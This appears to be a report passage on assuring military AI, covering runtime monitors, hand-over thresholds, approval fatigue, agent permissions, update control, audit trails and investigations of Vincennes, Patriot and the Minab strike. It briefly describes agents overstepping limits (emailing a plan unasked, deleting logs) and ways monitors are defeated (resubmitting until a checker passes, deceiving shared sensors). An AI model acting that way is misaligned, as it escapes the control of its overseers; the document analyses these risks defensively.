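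The strongest evidence from service comes from automatic ground collision avoidance, which overrides the pilot and pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. According to Air Combat Command, its tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate is below about 0.2% if the pull-ups were independent, or below about 3% if all those on one flight would have succeeded or failed together. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This shows that a simple override can work in combat aircraft, but it does not show that an override can catch the mistakes of a learned system that gives advice.

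### What must be true for the monitor to work

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out mathematically when a monitor keeps a machine safe whatever the learned component proposes. The component must be unable to bypass the monitor, the fallback must be safe, and the set of actions the monitor allows must be fixed in advance and contain no unsafe ones.

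Many designs instead test each proposal separately. Suppose a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and a planner keeps submitting new ones until it accepts one. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts an unsafe one within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

If a planning assistant redrafts a convoy route until a checking program passes it, the headquarters using it should limit the number of attempts. Suppose the program wrongly passes 5% of unsafe routes, and its errors are independent. The chance that it passes at least one unsafe route is then 40% after 10 unsafe drafts and 92% after 50. This can happen without any attempt to deceive.

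The monitor also needs accurate data. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns mobile phone networks, notes that earlier work on this design covers random errors in the monitor's measurements but largely leaves out deliberate corruption by an adversary. If the warship's aid and its monitor both rely on the same radar, an enemy who deceives that radar misleads both.

### What a monitor cannot catch in advice

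Instruments can measure the danger when an F-16 approaches the ground, and pulling up is nearly always safe. If the warship's aid wrongly gives an airliner a 94% probability of being hostile, however, the number breaks no rule and looks like any correct warning. There is also no safe default, because mislabelling an aircraft as hostile or as harmless can kill people. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that errors may be subtler in digital systems than in robots because digital systems' output is usually not physical.

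Wan and colleagues also prove that no monitor can be both reliable and useful when two situations look identical to it but require different decisions. For example, if an attacker copies an airliner's height, speed, route and identification reply, a monitor that lets the label "harmless" through for 90% of such airliners will also let it through for 90% of such attackers. Only new information, such as a sighting by another aircraft, would distinguish the two.

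A monitor can still catch some errors in advice. It can flag an aircraft whose recorded speed is physically impossible, an estimate that swings from 10% to 90% and back, or a summary containing a number that appears in none of its sources. It can also compare the number of radar contacts with the number on the display to detect whether the software has dropped any.

### Handing uncertain cases to people

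When the system is unsure, it can withdraw its answer and leave the case to a person. Suppose it makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and its makers set it to hand over the 200 cases about which it is least certain:

| | Cases | System's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Handed to people | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Left with the system | 800 | 15 | 1.9% |

The rule is useful, since 200 cases picked at random would contain only about eight errors. It misses the other 15 errors because it sorts cases by the system's certainty, which was high for those answers. An aid that relies too heavily on an easterly bearing, for example, makes its mistakes with high confidence. An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. Nesti and colleagues note that small malicious changes to an input can make a network wrong with very high confidence.

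People will also get some of the 200 cases wrong. If they make ten errors, the total is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%. The rule may fail when the crew needs it most, as it did for the satellite image models in the worst conditions.

At three minutes per case, the crew would spend ten hours on the 200 cases, 175 of which the system already had right. If the crew makes ten errors of its own, the rule removes 15 errors overall, or one for every 40 minutes of work. The cases also tend to arrive together, because jamming or bad weather makes the system unsure about many aircraft at once. If eight arrive within ten minutes, one officer has 24 minutes of work. A navy should therefore choose the hand-over threshold based on both how many errors it would remove and how many cases its crews can handle at the busiest times.

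The crew must also know that a hand-over has happened. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) makes this point about an armed drone, whose operator may not know which mode it is in or when a person can take back control. The school's chief test pilot told The Air Current that even the X-62A's safety pilots, who are waiting for a hand-over, find it "disconcerting". On the warship, the display could remove the aid's number, give the reason, and keep the aircraft on a simpler list ordered by how soon each could reach the ship.

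Repeated switching would make this worse. The makers could have the aid withdraw when its certainty falls below 70% and return only when it rises above 80%, so that small changes around one threshold don't keep turning the number on and off.

### Approval when recommendations arrive quickly

Human approval limits a system only if the person has time to find a reason to refuse. Automation bias weakens this check even when there is time, and a steady stream of requests weakens it further.

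Some of the clearest figures come from Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask its user before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a more telling test, which used dangerous commands, people stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), as Hyrax reports from the company's data. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands.

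Anthropic published these results while making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison, and the results come from programmers rather than officers on watch. The classifier is also a learned system rather than a simple verified monitor, and it missed 116 dangerous commands. Still, the drop during a session is a warning for any headquarters that relies on a person clicking "approve". Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that people read a whole plan more carefully than another small request. A staff could therefore ask its officers for fewer, larger approvals.

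It can also limit how fast recommendations arrive:

$$\text{maximum rate} = \frac{\text{number of checkers} \times \text{share of their time free for checking}}{\text{time per check}}$$

An officer who needs three minutes to check each recommendation and does nothing else can check at most 20 an hour. The working limit has to be lower because recommendations arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a check begins is 1.5 minutes at 10 an hour, 6 minutes at 16 and more than 28 minutes at 19. The time per check should be measured in a simulator, using officers who catch most of the planted errors, because those who approve everything will be much faster.

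US forces using Maven struck about one target every four minutes during the war with Iran. At that rate, if properly checking a target took one person 30 minutes, at least eight people would have to be checking targets at all times.

A rate limit suits proposals that can wait, such as supply plans or strikes on fixed targets. Warnings about aircraft approaching a ship can't wait, so the display could instead mark those nobody has checked, so that the captain does not mistake the system's ranking for a colleague's judgement. A calculation can show whether officers have time to check the warnings, but a trial is needed to find out whether they use that time to do so.

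### Permissions for agents

An agent built on a language model can do harm even if no one accepts its advice, because it can send messages, change files and start other programs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Pentagon's Agent Network scans intelligence systems to prepare options for commanders, which is hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive.

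The guidance's main principle is to give each agent only the access its task requires. It describes a hypothetical agent that installs security updates and can change files anywhere on a company's computers. When someone asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

For the agent that drafts convoy plans, a headquarters might set these permissions:

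| Step | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read road reports and fuel stocks | Allowed |
| Save a draft in its own folder | Allowed |
| Send the plan to the units | An officer confirms |
| Change a fuel order | An officer confirms |
| Delete a record | Blocked |
| Change its own permissions or start another agent | Blocked |

The agent from the earlier example, which emailed its plan to the units without being asked, would have had to wait for an officer's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which steps need approval. Software should check permissions at every step, because an attacker can exploit a permission that was valid only when the agent started. Requiring confirmation only for steps that are consequential or hard to reverse reduces the number of requests, which makes officers less likely to stop reading them.

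Permissions do not improve the agent's judgement. A plan that sends the convoy down a mined road would pass every rule in the table before it reached the officer. Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together, for example if the agent reads a secret report and copies a line from it into a draft that anyone can open. Limiting access is long-established practice in computer security, but the guidance illustrates its use with agents through invented scenarios, not measured results. It also acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

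### Controlling updates

An update can make a system better on average and still surprise its users. Suppose the old version of the aid made 20 errors on 1,000 test tracks and the new one makes 15. If the new version corrected 15 of the old errors, it also introduced 10 new ones, on tracks where the crew had learned to trust it. The European Defence Agency working group points out that operators have to adjust their expectations through training when a new version behaves differently. Testers should therefore give crews a list of the changed answers as well as the new score.

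A good monitor makes some updates safer. The X-62A's safety system lets a team change its AI pilots after a flight and fly the new versions within hours, according to an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory. Wan and colleagues' safety bound supports this, because it stays the same whatever component is behind the monitor. But the bound covers only the dangers that the monitor can block. A new AI pilot might stay within every limit and still fight badly. Most of the harm the warship's aid could do comes from plausible but wrong estimates, which a monitor would let through, so the navy has to retest the aid itself after every update.

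Language models pose a further problem because an outside supplier may control their updates. The Pentagon's AI portal now offers Grok and ChatGPT as well as Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If a supplier changes the model behind an assistant, earlier test results no longer apply to what staff are using, even if the assistant's name and interface stay the same. The contract should therefore fix the version, require notice of any change, and keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

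The retest should use the headquarters' own instructions, documents and tools, and include requests that could lead the agent to attempt a blocked step. If it attempts none in 300 independent tasks, the rate of such attempts on similar tasks is probably below 1%. One section of the staff could then use the new version for a few weeks before everyone else gets it. If the supplier refuses to keep a version unchanged, the headquarters can run a shorter set of tests every morning and suspend the agent when the results change.

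## Keeping records and investigating what went wrong

Restrictions and monitors will not stop every error, and investigators have to explain the rest from whatever records survive, which is sometimes very little. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that when the US government was asked about reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. An audit trail should at least allow investigators to determine whether AI was involved.

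### What the audit trail must hold

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the system's inputs, model version, settings, output and stated confidence, the explanation it displayed, and what the operator saw and did, all timestamped by a single clock.

Some parts of the record are easy to store badly. The inputs should include both the raw sensor reports and the merged values that the model received, because the merging may have caused the error. If an engineer can change the weights file without changing its version number, the record should also hold a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The system should save each explanation when it is produced, since many explanation methods rely on random samples and could give different reasons a month later. The record also has to show whether the relevant panel was open, because the system may have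 produced a warning that nobody had on screen.

For the fictional warship, the record of one encounter with track 27 might look like this:

| Time | Event | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start of watch | Crew switches on the aid | Version 3.2 and the hash of its weights; northern sea area; "High" means above 0.70; military-radar receiver not working |
| 14:02:04 | Aid updates track 27 | 26 miles away to the east, 480 knots, steady at 6,000 feet, outside the airway, no identification reply; the source and age of each reading |
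| 14:02:04 | Aid produces its output | 0.94, "High", first of 14 aircraft; few similar aircraft in the training recordings |
| 14:02:24 | Officer opens the panel for nine seconds | Copy of the screen. For: speed, position outside the airway, no reply. Against: steady altitude |
| 14:02:40, 14:03:20 | Officer sends two radio warnings | Voice recording; no answer |
| 14:04:00 | Officer briefs the captain | Voice recording: "Probably hostile, no answer to two warnings" |
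| 14:04:10 | Aircraft answers the identification signal | New output of 0.40 |
| 14:04:16 | Captain orders the crew to hold fire | Voice recording and a copy of the captain's screen |
| 15:10 | Air traffic control identifies an airliner | Outcome, with its source |

The last line is most likely to be missing, because a crew often never finds out what an aircraft was. Without that line, nobody can tell whether 0.94 was a mistake.

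Storage is a minor problem for data like these. If the aid updates 60 aircraft every four seconds, it produces about 1.3 million records a day, or 1.3 gigabytes at a kilobyte each. Screen and voice recordings take far more space, so a navy might keep those for only a few weeks unless someone reports an incident.

### Working through an incident

Investigators start by preserving the evidence. They copy the records, keep version 3.2 from being overwritten by the next update, and leave the broken receiver as it is. They also interview each crew member before anyone sees the recordings, since people tend to adjust their memories to fit them.

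Next, investigators replay the encounter by feeding the stored inputs into the same version of the aid. If the result is 0.94 again, the record probably contains everything used in the calculation. If the result is different, such as 0.71, the record is missing something that affected the output, perhaps the aircraft's earlier movements.

The investigators then vary the inputs one at a time. In the replay, the identification reply lowers the probability to 0.40, as it did at sea. Replacing the easterly bearing with one typical of civil flights lowers it to 0.25. The panel's explanation was therefore unfaithful, because it omitted bearing, the input with the greatest effect. This experiment shows which inputs changed the output, but investigators need the network's training records to find out why it learned to rely on bearing.

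One encounter could be a fluke, so the investigators look for similar cases. Suppose the archive has 400 aircraft that later proved harmless. The aid marked 30 of the 100 from the east as "High" (30%), compared with 9 of the other 300 (3%). Aircraft from the east might also fly faster or lower than the rest, so the investigators compare aircraft of similar speed and height.

Finally, they separate the faults, because each has a different remedy:

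| Where the fault lies | How to recognise it | In this encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An input was wrong, late or out of date when it reached the model | The airliner's identification reply arrived two minutes late |
| Model | Correct inputs give a bad output, and the replay repeats it | The network relied too heavily on bearing |
| Interface | The display hid or misdescribed something the system had | The panel left bearing out |
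| Procedure | The crew followed their orders, and the orders were inadequate | Nobody had to check the flight schedules |
| Judgement | The crew had the information and the time to do better | The officer did not tell the captain that the aid had seen few similar aircraft |

Poor judgement is the easiest fault to allege once the outcome is known. Investigators can test the allegation more fairly by showing the same recording, without the outcome, to 20 other officers. If 15 of them would have given the captain the same briefing, retraining or disciplining one officer will not prevent the next error.

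### Why a language model may not repeat itself

Investigators who rerun a query to a language model may not get the same answer that a staff officer acted on. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and most products then pick one partly at random. A different choice early in an answer can change the rest of it.

Turning the randomness off does not guarantee that a model will give the same answer to the same request. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable words the model picks. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025),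 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. Software that kept the order of calculation fixed made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly.

The model's surroundings also change. The supplier may have replaced the model, or someone may have edited a document that the assistant searched. The record should therefore hold:

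- the complete text that the model received, including hidden instructions and earlier messages
- copies of the documents it retrieved, since links may lead to newer versions
- each search or program it ran, and the result
- the exact model version, the randomness setting and any random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices)
- the complete answer, and the working text if the product makes it available

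The saved answer is the evidence of what the officer read. Replays are used to estimate how often the model makes the same mistake. If 40 of 100 replays repeat it, the headquarters has a common fault to fix. If none does, the rate is probably below 3%, but the saved answer still shows that the error happened.

Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on the one before. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole sequence has a 36% chance. Investigators can instead replay each step separately with its recorded inputs and look for the one that introduced the error.

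### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and recorded its data on tape, so the US Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare that data with what the crew had said.

The tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily after take-off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and sending a civil identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought the military code had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment set to that location while the airliner flew on.

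The captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The large screens in the operations room did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from small numerical displays and work out whether it was rising. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably led people to distort what they read.

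Later analysts put more weight on the interface. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a falling altitude. It is uncertain whether this misled the crew, but a recording of each console's display might have settled the question.

Aegis did not learn from data, but the case also applies to systems that do. The crew acted on a wrong estimate even though the system's central estimate was right, so a more accurate model or a better account of its reasoning might not have saved the airliner. Investigators discovered this mismatch only because they had the system's data as well as the crew's testimony. For a learned system, they would also need records of its output and of what the screen showed, since the display might have caused the mistake.

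### Patriot, 2003

The loss of the British Tornado began when the Patriot system misclassified the aircraft as a missile because of its flight path. The operators saw a missile symbol heading towards them, sent an identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The Patriot crew had little other information. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. Ten days later, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

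The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed these incidents and published a summary of its report in 2005. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, that Patriot units lacked a shared picture of the air, and that the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the air war. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is roughly 1 in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent flights without a failure to show that the risk was lower than that.

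The Patriot's rules were readable, but they left much of what went wrong unexplained. Investigators also needed evidence about the aircraft's maintenance, the state of the battery's radios and the training syllabus. An investigation of a learned system would need all of this evidence too.

### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Other counts of the dead range from about 150 to 182, the figure Iranian state media reported. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region,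 conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). The school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall appeared between the two between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

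Public evidence supports those facts. But most newspaper reporting on the cause comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The best supported of these reports is that the intelligence was out of date. The Washington Post (2026) and other outlets reported this within two weeks of the strike, and later accounts by CNN and Bloomberg agree. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation. In that investigation, officials said that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. They also said that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site, after cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten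 people to one. Erfan's headline overstates the findings, which list reliance on AI as one of several contributing causes.

The role of AI is in dispute. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven Smart System included it among its recommended targets, and that some staff trusted those recommendations too much. If they are right, Maven may have correctly processed bad data. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper added that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a person made the final decision,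 but the software could still have contributed.

The accounts also differ on whether anyone received a warning. According to Erfan's summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, and it did not. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the sources meant different software or different alerts.

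A good audit trail could resolve much of this. Copies of the reviewers' screens would show whether an alert appeared, and the log would show who dismissed it. Semafor describes a computer-vision check that compares old and new satellite images. Reviewers could have requested it, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone did. A log would record any such request. Investigators could also rerun the target list with the analyst's 2019 note added. If the school stayed on the list, the missing database connection would not be the only problem.

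Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. The company later added features to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Erfan treats this change as an indication of what went wrong, but it is weak evidence of fault, since a careful company would make it whether or not its software had caused the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that targeting experts proposed something simpler, automatically comparing each target with public maps. For a commander, the most useful explanation might have been the date when someone last verified the site.

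The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US House body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. None of the five represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so their testimony is better evidence of what outside experts fear than of what happened at Minab. One of them, Steven Feldstein of Carnegie, later told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review intelligence and that design flaws can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of combining it.

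### Routine audit and near misses

Investigations start after something has visibly gone wrong. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends more on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than on whether a person or a machine decides.

The simplest routine check is to review a random sample of decisions, including those where everyone agreed with the system. If 1% of the roughly 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran had been chosen using outdated intelligence, a random sample of 300 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At 30 minutes per target, the review would have taken 150 hours. Auditors should sample targets before they are struck, so that the review can help prevent mistaken strikes as well as explain them.

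Auditors can also track how often people override the system, but the rate alone is ambiguous. If overrides fall from 8% of recommendations to 2%, the system may have improved. But if it is still wrong 7% of the time, users are now missing at least five of every seven errors. So auditors need to find out which overrides were correct.

Near misses are more common than accidents and can reveal the same faults. Within two days of the Tornado's loss in 2003, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, but the F/A-18 pilot died little more than a week later.

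Civil aviation learned to share such warnings after a crash in 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no common system for passing the warning on. The United States set one up in 1976, run by NASA rather than the Federal Aviation Administration, which disciplines pilots. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

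International aviation rules also separate accident investigation from blame, and many airlines routinely analyse recorded data from flights where nothing went wrong. A navy could do both. The captain who held fire on track 27 has little reason to report the encounter if the report may end up in a disciplinary file.

Other ships and services could then get the warning through a shared military repository, like the one in the US Senate committee's draft. An entry might contain only the finding that version 3.2 overrated the threat from harmless aircraft approaching from one direction, without the place or sensor details. Such reports are good for finding faults, but because people choose what to report, the random samples are needed to measure how common those faults are.

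### Who may read the records

A detailed audit trail would be valuable to an enemy because it would contain radar ranges, intelligence sources and the conditions in which the system fails. Encryption helps protect this information. The crew might also want to alter the trail after a mistake. The software can make such changes detectable by including in each record a hash of the previous one, provided that someone off the ship holds a copy of the latest hash.

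Access to the records should depend on a person's job. Engineers need the inputs and outputs but seldom the voice recordings, and auditors need the operators' actions but not always their names. Accident investigators need everything, including restricted intelligence reports, so a navy should give some investigators security clearance in advance.

Investigators may also need material that only the supplier has, such as training data, server logs or an old version of the model. The contract should require the supplier to preserve this material after an incident and give investigators direct access to it, because the supplier's own analysis is useful but not independent. Palantir's answer on Minab also shows why a contract should state who must detect outdated data. Otherwise, the military and the supplier can each assume the other is doing it.

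The public and legislators usually see only what officials choose to release. The Pentagon published a censored version of Fogarty's report about seven weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. It did not disclose that the ship had been in Iranian waters, a fact that Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer at the time, acknowledged in 1992.

Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had released nothing comparable. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an independent inquiry had submitted its findings to Central Command in April, and an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to wait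 until after the 3 November midterm elections.

Some of the delay may be justified, but other users of the same software cannot learn from findings they have not seen. A navy could reduce this problem by sending a short technical warning to every unit that uses a system as soon as investigators identify a likely fault, and leaving questions of blame and publication for later.
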